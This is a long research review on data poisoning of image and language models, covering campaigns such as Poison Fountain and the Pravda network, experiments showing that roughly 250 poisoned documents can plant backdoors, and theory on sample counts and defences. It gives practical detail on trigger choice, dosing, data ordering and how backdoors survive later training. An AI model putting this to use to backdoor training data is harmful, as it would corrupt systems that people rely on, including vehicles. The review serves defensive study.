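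The evidence that Nightshade changes models comes from the laboratory. Its developers reported that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, responds to a particular prompt. Other researchers later found that such protections weaken when the people training the model adapt their methods or simply enlarge the images with upscaling software first. Nightshade is designed to attack image generators, so even widespread success would not necessarily harm the kind of encoder that a road-scene detector uses.

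### Poison Fountain and the crawler traps

In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed corrupt material to AI companies' crawlers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its organisers as writing that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Participating websites forward crawlers' requests to the project's server, which generates a new piece of faulty code or text each time. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing movement.

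Poison Fountain is easy to confuse with crawler traps such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, both released in January 2025. These traps send a crawler into an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth, and any harm to a model is a side effect.

Zhang and colleagues traced this material from the servers towards the training sets. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. About 68% of those contained at least one real error, such as a made-up fact or broken program logic, so nearly a third of the checked responses were apparently harmless.

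The researchers then looked for the tools' output in Common Crawl. From January to June 2026, the archive stored 14 distinct documents from Poison Fountain, 495 from the Nepenthes maze and 55 from a trap that a blogger had built. It also stored 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which the researchers counted separately because the Reddit posts they studied didn't mention them. The tools' developers ran all of these sites. The researchers found one Poison Fountain site run by someone else, but Common Crawl had no record of it. The archive therefore contains no evidence that Poison Fountain's supporters, as opposed to its founder, have gotten any of its output into Common Crawl.

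A page in Common Crawl still has to get past a developer's filters. The researchers ran Poison Fountain's text through rebuilt versions of three well-known filtering pipelines, and between 0.1% and 50.8% survived, depending on the pipeline. None of the three removed text for being wrong. A fourth pipeline let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. However, that pipeline takes its code from public repositories, not web pages, so somebody would have to upload the faulty code there first.

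The only confirmed case in a released training set is a single page from Nepenthes. Zhang and colleagues found it by searching two monthly crawls in FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered web text. The two crawls contain more than 443 million documents, so the poisoning rate is roughly 0.0000002%, if the page counts as poison at all. FineWeb's crawls stopped in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so they could not have included anything from it.

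Nobody has shown that any of this changed a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one to test it. It would be surprising if it had. The errors in Poison Fountain's output have no common trigger or target, so at most they would make a model slightly worse in general, and that sort of attack usually needs a large share of the training data. Fourteen documents in an archive of billions of pages is far too small a share. The AI companies' own crawlers may have collected far more, but the companies do not publish what they fetch or keep.

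### Propaganda written for machines

The best-resourced campaign appears to be the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, many with the help of AI. DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. The report describes an audit that found the network's articles in Common Crawl and signs that language models had absorbed some of them.

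Researchers disagree about whether the articles have changed chatbots' answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an audit of ten chatbots, which found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. Because of this risk, the developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, filtered Russian-language data with special care. But *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test that found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models. It concludes that chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked sites mainly where better information is scarce. A chatbot that can search the web may also repeat a false story it has just found online, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show that its training data were poisoned.

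There is better evidence that ordinary state media affect models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied open training sets, ran training experiments and tested commercial models. The researchers wrote in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that news produced by the Chinese state was 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set built from Common Crawl. When they added more of this text to a model's training data, its answers changed. The articles were not an attack on models, so this is not data poisoning as defined here. It does show that whoever publishes enough text on a subject can influence models without tampering, though the amount is enormous compared with the few hundred samples an outsider might plant.

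### Incidents that are often called poisoning

Lists of real attacks often include cases that were not attacks. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum on national security, describes four prominent "real-world" cases. They include the Pravda network, but also two research studies. One, described as the "manipulation" of Wikipedia and LAION in 2023, is the study by Carlini and colleagues, who tampered with neither. The other is a 2018 study on models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

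The remaining case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016, users quickly taught it to be offensive. This is the closest of the four to a confirmed attack, since outsiders deliberately supplied the data and the system's behaviour changed. But Tay learned from strangers' messages almost immediately, and developers do not train perception models that way.

Other incidents involve live search results. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about reporters' skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, most likely because they had looked the article up. Despite Schneier's title, this was almost certainly not training-data poisoning, because companies do not retrain their leading models overnight. Live search probably also explains why DuckDuckGo's AI search summary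 falsely claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that claim in connection with a Reddit group of 46,000 followers. Deleting the source page would normally fix a false search result, but it would not fix a model already trained on the page.

Unlike poisoned training data, malware can do harm without a model learning anything from it. In June 2026 somebody used a contributor's account to add harmful files to one of Microsoft's code repositories on GitHub, according to the security company StepSecurity. The files ran automatically when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool, and GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. An attack like this takes over the developer's computer, as would malware hidden in a dataset file if it ran when somebody opened the file.

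The two kinds of attack can overlap. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets could lead coding agents to run malicious code. Such an attack would work through the model's training, but Microsoft lists the article as research, so it is weak evidence that anyone has done this to a real victim.

OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes an alleged covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large models. Outsiders cannot check the allegations, and the summary, which is AI-generated, names no dataset or model.

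### Vehicles, robots and the lack of reports

A general search on 6 December 2026 for poisoning incidents found no confirmed case involving a perception model in a vehicle or robot. The search did not focus on the car or robotics industries, so it could have missed a case that only specialist publications covered.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. Call that probability *p*, and assume that nobody reports attacks that did not happen. Then

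odds of an attack, given no reports = (1 − *p*) × odds of an attack before looking

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an attacker has poisoned a carmaker's data. If such an attack would become public nine times out of ten, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 2%. If it would become public only one time in twenty, the estimate should fall only to about 19%.

For vehicles, *p* is probably low. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. Even if a trigger caused an accident, the public would learn of the poisoning only if investigators traced the error to a few recordings in a private collection and the carmaker disclosed it. A company that found bad samples before training would have little reason to announce it. For LAION or Wikipedia, *p* should be higher, because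 anyone can inspect the data.

The same formula also shows that a lack of reports can never make an attack more likely than it seemed beforehand, however stealthy the attack would be, because 1 − *p* is never greater than one. Anyone who believes that attackers are already poisoning fleet data needs some other reason, such as evidence of a motive or of an actual attempt.

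## Language-model experiments on the number of poisoned samples

No known real-world attack shows how many poisoned samples it takes to change a large model. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own training data, mostly for language models. The largest of these, published in October 2025, found that the number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset. Later studies had broadly similar results, but some needed many more samples.

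### 72 models trained on poisoned text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Earlier pretraining experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 study. Few outsiders could get that many documents into the training data, so large models looked fairly safe.

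Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, so the largest model's training set had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each training set.

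Scaling the data with the model is realistic, but larger models also learn more from each example, which could hide any weakening of the attack by the extra clean text. The researchers therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and poison count with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

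### How they measured gibberish

The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that this behaviour can be measured straight after pretraining. Many behaviours that are more harmful, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

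The measure was perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that were unlikely to come next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

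An average increase of 200 could come from moderate gibberish on every prompt or extreme gibberish on some, so it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. But the increases were so far above the threshold of 50 that the exact cutoff makes little difference to the result.

### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens.

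| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Approximate rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The last column comes from Anthropic's published chart. The smallest model was the least affected, even though its poisoning rate was about 22 times that of the largest. If the share of poisoned text determined success, it should have been the most affected. With 500 documents the differences nearly disappeared, and all four sizes had final increases of about 355 to 460.

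The runs with half and double the data also suggest that diluting the poison with more clean text matters little. In the 600-million-parameter models, the gibberish appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the full training run used 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. This is the study's clearest evidence on dilution, because the model stays the same and only the amount of clean text changes. However, it covers only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller model sizes.

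The figure of 250 is also only a rough minimum, and this backdoor may need closer to 100 poisoned documents. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, and in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models the effect began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

The researchers put the 250 documents directly into the finished training set. An outsider would have to post far more than 250 to get that many included, as the comment-posting simulation by Graf and colleagues showed.

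### A second backdoor and the spacing of the samples

Producing gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even when the poisoning rate varied between 0.1% and 5%.

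The spacing of the samples did make some difference. When the researchers packed more poisoned samples into each batch of training examples, the attack needed more of them in total. A model updates its parameters after each batch, and they suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned data to learn the attack, so many samples in a single batch are partly wasted. An outsider's samples would normally be spread thinly through a large dataset, so the attacker would need fewer of them.

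In another test, they gave fully poisoned batches to copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training. With the learning rate (the size of each update) held constant, all three copies learned the backdoor after four poisoned batches, so the earlier clean training gave no protection. But each batch held 1,024 samples, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned samples, roughly 16 times the 250 that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor. The high concentration of poisoned samples in each batch probably accounts for part of this difference, but the result is still a reason not to treat 250 as a constant that applies to every backdoor.

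### Fine-tuning sets from 1,000 to 100,000 samples

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and developers often buy them from contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and the number of poisoned samples again largely determined the attack success rate. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

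They repeated the language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples in every case. That is a poisoning rate of 5% to 9% in the smallest set but only 0.05% to 0.09% in the largest. Training on the largest set was expensive, so most of its results come from a single run.

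The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Reducing the service's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of samples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. An outsider cannot choose this setting and usually does not know it. GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more samples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. The researchers could not tell why because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model.

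"Near-constant" allows for a small effect of dataset size, which the researchers tried to describe by fitting equations to their results. For Llama they obtained

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned samples. According to this equation, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore costs the attacker four more samples. For the Pythia experiments, the best equation did not include the size of the dataset at all.

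The exact numbers are not very reliable. The corresponding equation for GPT-3.5-turbo, with its constants rounded as published, gives 32 and 37 samples, well below the 50 to 90 the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues also warn that other equations would fit about as well. The fits support very slow growth within the tested range, but they are a poor basis for predictions about a dataset a thousand times larger.

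Other fine-tuning experiments have also found that a fixed number of poisoned samples can remain effective as the dataset grows. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, trained models to answer "Sure" when a trigger word followed a request they would normally refuse. With more than about 50 poisoned samples, the models gave this answer almost every time, in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and in models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested poisoning meant to make a model reveal its fine-tuning data. It found that 100 poisoned samples remained about as effective when the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 samples.

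### A backdoor that needed at least 750 samples

The number of poisoned samples can determine whether an attack succeeds, and the number needed can still be large. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, separately varying the number of poisoned samples (25 to 3,181) and clean samples (795 to 3,181). The backdoor made the model take a hidden action in addition to the one the user requested. The researchers counted a run as successful if the attack worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

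No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, and success became common only from about 1,000. A high poisoning rate did not help, since 750 samples made up 49% of the smallest dataset. Success showed no steady trend when the researchers grouped the runs by poisoning rate instead of by count. This is good evidence that the count mattered, not the rate, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues.

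Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data but different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, though their training losses, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its data, were almost identical. An attacker gets only one attempt at a developer's training run and can't choose the seed, so a cautious attacker would have to supply more poisoned samples than the minimum.

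It is unclear why this backdoor needed at least eight times as many samples as the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo. An extra action is more complicated to learn than a change of language, but the studies also used different models, training settings and definitions of success. In a driving dataset, one dishonest annotator might be able to supply 50 poisoned samples but not 1,000.

### When clean data help the attacker

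Clean data can also make a backdoor more precise, so that the model rarely misbehaves without the trigger and is much harder to catch. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models trained on at least as many clean as poisoned samples misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Among those trained on mostly poisoned samples, only 7 of 27 did.

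Some backdoors appear only when the training data also includes clean samples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of that model, told to answer only in German, had written the lists in response to requests that all included the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from the ordinary model, requested with other names or no name, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

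Their explanation is that the poisoned samples alone do not show whether the unusual behaviour belongs to the task or to the trigger. Clean samples of the same task, without the trigger, show that it belongs to the trigger. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect and somewhat weakened it when added to the mixture.

The same 5,000 poisoned samples were harmless in one dataset and effective in another, which suggests that the count is not the only thing that matters. Adding clean data strengthened the poison here, so the result does not support the idea that a larger dataset dilutes it. Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned samples, however much clean data they added. These results mean that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

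### How further clean training weakened the backdoor

A pretrained model usually goes through several more stages of training before use. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues kept training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps after the language-switching backdoor had reached nearly 100% success. The success rate fell slowly, and how far it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples. They had too few examples to say which ways of mixing make the backdoor last longest.

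Clean training after poisoning also helped the attacker at first, by making the backdoor harder to notice. Immediately after poisoning, some models switched language even in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon removed this fault, while the real backdoor faded more slowly.

When the researchers put all of Llama's poisoned samples at the beginning of fine-tuning, the backdoor attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean samples. The order of the data therefore matters, even if the total amount of clean data hardly does when clean and poisoned samples are mixed together. Poisoned samples placed at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but they were ineffective when the learning rate shrank towards the end, as it does in many training runs.

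The strongest remedy was training aimed at the unwanted behaviour. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. This method did not require knowing the trigger, but it did in effect require knowing what the backdoor would make the model do, which a real developer may not know. The researchers did no further training on their 72 gibberish models, so the paper's best-known result concerns models that nobody would yet release.

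### Survival through a full clean pipeline

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested more realistically whether a backdoor survives later training, and used a more dangerous one, which made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining data of three models, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, through three further stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

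With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and the more effective of two triggers, the attack success rate for the largest model was 92.0% after the first of these stages, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, so the later stages did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study as earlier evidence that a backdoor can survive later training, but Souly and colleagues report that their own pretraining backdoor did not persist. The two results are compatible because Souly and colleagues trained directly against the unwanted behaviour, while Hu and colleagues used general training that never contradicted the behaviour.

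The researchers ran each test prompt 32 times, and the 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which the agent ran the command at least once. On a single try, the average success rate was 50.9%. If every prompt had that chance on each try, virtually all of them would have succeeded at least once in 32, so the remaining 7.3% must have been far less likely than the rest to trigger the command. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who needs only one success among many uses. With the other trigger, a rare string of characters, the corresponding figures were only 10.5% and 1.8%.

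Larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. In these main experiments, all three trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 100 million, were poisoned. The comparison therefore tests the effect of model size, but it cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the training data, because both were the same for every model.

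The researchers also reduced the dose for the largest model, using the rare trigger and one run per dose:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest dose worked slightly better than one 20 times as large, which Hu and colleagues attribute to random variation. It contained about 500,000 tokens, spread over 2,500 short documents, and produced the harmful command about once in 1,400 tries. Souly and colleagues reliably made models write gibberish with slightly less poisoned text, 420,000 tokens in 250 longer documents. The backdoor of Hu and colleagues had to survive three more stages of training and produce a much more specific behaviour, and the experiment cannot show how much each of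 these lowered the success rate.

In a few additional runs, the number of poisoned documents stayed fixed while the dataset grew with the model, from 15 billion to 100 billion tokens. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at all three sizes. That does not contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, because these documents were so short that 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, so it neither stayed constant nor fell steadily as the data grew. Each setting had only one run, and results in the main experiments varied widely between seeds, so these runs are weak evidence on whether a fixed count works for complex behaviours.

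For a road-scene detector, the relevant later training is fine-tuning an encoder on driving data. Those data would probably not contradict a backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger with correct labels, so the general training in Hu and colleagues' study is the closer comparison. But neither study shows how later training would affect a visual backdoor.

### Larger models, complex behaviours and images

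The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, are far larger, and nobody has published a comparable test on one. Both studies give some reason to expect that the attack would still work, since extra clean text did little to stop the gibberish backdoor and larger models retained the harmful command better, but this is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas developers often train smaller models on many more. Many developers also train on carefully selected text after the main pretraining, and Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

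The numbers for complex behaviours are even less certain. In fine-tuning, 50 to 90 samples were enough for a language switch, while a hidden action took at least 750. In pretraining, an agent barely learned to run a command from 2,500 poisoned documents. Nobody has varied the complexity of the behaviour while keeping the model and training method the same, so how much each contributes is unknown. Making a detector read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign seems closer to the simple behaviours, but this is a guess by analogy.

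Nearly all of this evidence concerns text, but Clarke and colleagues also tested a small classifier of handwritten digits. Adding 9,000 clean images to 500 poisoned ones raised the attack success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. This shows that clean images can strengthen a visual backdoor, but not how many poisoned images a large encoder would need. The text figures can't be converted directly into image figures, because a language model learns from every token it predicts. One poisoned document in the gibberish experiment therefore gave the model hundreds of chances to learn the behaviour, while an image with a short caption probably gives an encoder far fewer.

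## Theory: when the count matters and when the share does

In most of the language-model experiments, the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share. The results don't show why, or when this would stop being true. A simple model that can be worked out by hand gives a fair idea of the answer.

### One weight for one trigger

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a linear model classifies signs as stop signs or speed-limit signs by adding up weighted features. One feature is 1 if the sign has a yellow square on it and 0 otherwise, and its weight, w, starts at zero. The model trains on the data once, in batches of B samples. After each batch, w changes by the learning rate η times the batch's average gradient, which measures how much a change in w would reduce the error.

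No clean sample has a yellow square, so clean samples leave w alone. Each poisoned sample adds about ηg/B, where g is the size of its gradient. After m poisoned samples,

w ≈ mηg/B

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. With η = 0.1, g = 1 and B = 100, each poisoned sample adds 0.001 to w. If the model misreads the sign once w passes 0.2, the attacker needs about 200 samples, whether the dataset has one million samples or one hundred million. The formula describes only the early growth of w, because g shrinks as the model learns the false label.

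Most developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With decay of strength λ, a step removes ηλw. If the poisoning rate is p, an average batch contains pB poisoned samples, which together add ηpg. The weight stops growing when the two amounts are equal:

w ≈ pg/λ

The share of poisoned samples, rather than their count, now determines whether the attack works, but only once w has settled. That takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps, or 10 million samples, if λ = 0.0001. Training on a dataset of one million samples ends long before that, and 250 evenly spread poisoned samples bring w to about 0.24, which is enough for the attack to work. In a dataset of one hundred million, the same 250 leave w at 0.025, and the attacker would need about 2,000.

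Some experiments fit this picture. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that models that are inflexible enough can stay accurate on clean data without learning the backdoor, and weight decay is one way to limit flexibility. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned image-text pairs worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs, but the effect of 75 weakened once the dataset reached 2 million. Weight decay is only one possible reason for the weakening.

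### Everyday objects as triggers

The calculation changes again if the trigger also occurs in clean data. Let q be the share of the dataset made up of stop signs that happen to have a yellow square and a correct label. Ignore weight decay, and suppose that the poisoned samples pull w towards 1 and these clean ones pull it towards 0. If training minimises the squared error, the result is

w = p/(p + q)

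To push w past 0.2, the attacker needs at least one poisoned sample for every four clean ones that show the trigger. If a dataset of one million contains 4,000 such clean samples, the attacker needs 1,000 poisoned ones. A dataset of one hundred million from the same source would contain 400,000 and require 100,000 poisoned ones, so in this case a larger dataset does protect the model.

An everyday object can still make a good trigger if it rarely appears with the target, because the clean samples that matter are those that show both. Driving data are full of pedestrians with shopping bags, so an attacker who wanted a model to miss pedestrians carrying bags would have to outweigh many correct examples. A red balloon tied to a stop sign is just as cheap, but very few recordings would show one. Developers could use the same effect by adding correctly labelled pictures of likely triggers, though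 they would have to guess what the attacker had chosen.

With only one weight, this model can't capture every effect. Clean samples without the trigger do nothing in it, but Clarke and colleagues found that such samples can strengthen a backdoor.

### Published results on the number of samples

The closest published result to the case without weight decay comes from Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They proved that if clean data never use some feature and the trigger does, a sufficient number of poisoned samples will plant a backdoor however many clean samples there are. Up to a constant factor, it is enough to have

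m = (V + ln(1/δ))/ε

where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. A linear model with 1,000 features has V = 1,001, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 10,000. This number is sufficient, not necessary, and real attacks may need far fewer. The proof also assumes that training finds a model with no errors on the training set, poisoned samples included.

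Even a single sample can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for an attacker who has never seen the clean data and knows only a few general facts, such as the size of the dataset and the training settings. For a linear classifier, the poisoned sample must have a length r of more than

½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

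Here n is the number of training samples, R is the greatest length of a clean sample, C is a training setting, and τ limits how closely the poisoned sample's direction may match that of any clean one. If the directions don't overlap, τ is zero and the length required of the poisoned sample doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If they do overlap, the required length grows almost in proportion to n. With τ = 0.01 and a million samples, the poisoned sample must be about 10,000 times the length of the longest clean sample.

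A larger dataset therefore still protects the model, because the attacker needs a more extreme sample, though not more samples. An ordinary image file has a fixed range of brightness and could not hold a sample that extreme. In tests on standard datasets, samples much less extreme than the formula requires were enough. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would detect them.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a share π of one class. The strength, α, is how far the trigger moves a sample from the clean data. For a linear model, success depends on πα². For a model that also learns a feature of its own, success depends on πα⁴, because the poisoned data create a detector for the trigger whose response grows much faster with strength. If the share falls by a factor of 100,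 the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong for the feature-learning model. In both models, the loss of clean accuracy is only of order π², which helps explain why ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors.

They present this as a possible mechanism for the near-constant counts in language models, but it explains only part of the pattern. In their model, an attacker who keeps the trigger and the number of poisoned samples fixed still becomes less successful as the clean data grow. The mathematics also concerns a single artificial neuron. Their main experiments used poisoned shares from 1% to 36% and samples drawn from bell-shaped distributions fitted to image datasets, so applying the results to a web-scale encoder requires a large extrapolation.

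These results differ mainly in what they assume about clean data. Manoj and Blum assume that clean data contain nothing in the trigger's direction, so nothing counteracts the poison. Seddik and Seddik assume that clean data vary in every direction, so they always counteract the poison to some degree, and the share matters. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly concludes that success depends on the poisoning rate and on the trigger's distance from the clean data. A rare string of characters in a text probably comes close to meeting Manoj and Blum's assumption, and a distinctive object in a camera image might too. A faint pattern in a camera image does not, because pixels vary everywhere.

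### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The results above concern ordinary training. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) asked how much poison the best possible defence could tolerate. Suppose even the best learning method needs n clean samples to classify a particular input reliably. They conjecture that, in a dataset of N samples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned samples and still classify that input correctly.

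If N is 1,000,000 and n is 1,000, the limit is on the order of 1,000 poisoned samples, or 0.1% of the dataset. The true figure might differ by a constant factor and be, for example, 300 or 3,000. The reasoning is that a method needs about 1,000 samples to learn the task, and at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a random 1,000 will contain one poisoned sample on average.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified problems:

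- Each class forms a perfectly separate group, and the method has only to learn which name belongs to which group. With k equally common classes, n is at least of order k, and an attacker can succeed by swapping two classes' labels, which alters 2N/k samples. For 43 kinds of traffic sign, that is 4.7% of the data.
- The inputs have nothing in common, so the method can only memorise them. With m equally common inputs, n is at least of order m, and the attacker removes every copy of the chosen input, about N/m samples.
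- Each class is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. Here too, n and the share that the attacker must alter are inversely proportional.

It remains a conjecture for real images and neural networks. It also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove samples. The proof for memorised inputs relies entirely on removing samples, which someone who only posts pictures online cannot do.

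A limit that grows with N is consistent with the finding that about 250 documents were enough at every size Souly and colleagues tested, because the conjecture puts an upper limit on the best defence, and ordinary training is not the best defence. More data could therefore help a good defence without protecting a developer who uses none. Suppose that n is 1,000 and undefended training fails at 250 poisoned samples whatever the size of the dataset. The best defence might survive about 1,000 poisoned samples in a dataset of one million and about 100,000 in a dataset of one hundred million, but undefended training would fail at 250 in both.

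The limit may also be lower for triggered inputs, because n depends on the input, and a stop sign with a strange object on it could take more clean samples to learn than a plain one. But the limit applies to an attack on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates how effective attacks meant to cause errors everywhere are, because the samples that spoil one prediction may not spoil another.

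*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves a result that does not depend on the conjecture. On the hardest data, poisoning a share η of the training set can increase any learning method's error by an amount on the order of √(dη), where d measures the complexity of the task and η is below 1/d. If the number of poisoned samples is fixed, making the dataset four times as large halves this bound, so the share also matters for the best possible learner.

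### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduces a defence with a guarantee. The developer divides the training set into k separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on each sample's content, then trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. An added sample enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

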